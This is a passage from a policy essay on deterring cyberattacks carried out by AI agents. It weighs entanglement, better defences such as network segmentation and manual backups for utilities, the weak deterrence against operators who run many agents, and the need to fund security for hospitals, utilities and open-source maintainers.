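Entanglement means that states depend on the same markets and networks. Russia's NotPetya worm, for example, also hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. A country that trades heavily with its victim has more to lose from this kind of damage than an isolated one such as North Korea. But entanglement does little to discourage espionage, which usually leaves the victim's systems working.

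Denial also lets the threat of punishment deter with weaker attribution. In the first example, deterring an attack worth 10 required a 25 per cent chance of punishment. If better defences cut the attacker's chance of success to 30 per cent, the expected gain falls to 3 and a 7.5 per cent chance is enough.

Ordinary security measures still work against agents. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* concludes that the agents in the espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025 exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software. Balassone and colleagues' agents also did far worse against the network with stricter internal barriers, though other differences between the two networks may explain part of the gap.

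Dubber and Lazar recommend dividing networks into separate parts and giving power and water systems manual controls and backups that don't depend on computers. These measures would help whether the agents belonged to a state, a gang or nobody. Operators have long been given this advice and have often ignored it because of the cost. Dubber and Lazar don't expect a treaty to make these defenses unnecessary, since inspectors would have trouble verifying a ban. A state that revealed its attack tools to prove compliance would make them useless, because others could then fix the flaws they exploit.

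Denial's main weakness is that an agent's operator loses very little when an attack fails. A human team that fails at one hospital has wasted weeks of work, but an operator with a thousand agents can try every hospital in the country and needs only a few to have poor defences. Good defences then protect the hospitals that have them but don't discourage the operator.

Poorly funded organisations would need help to keep up. Just Security names regional utilities, healthcare providers and the volunteers who maintain open-source software as groups that already struggle with basic security. New tools can also add to their work. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of flaws after people flooded them with poor reports written by AI. Few governments would retaliate over an attack on one small hospital or software project, so spending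 money on their defences would probably protect them better than spending it on tracing attackers.
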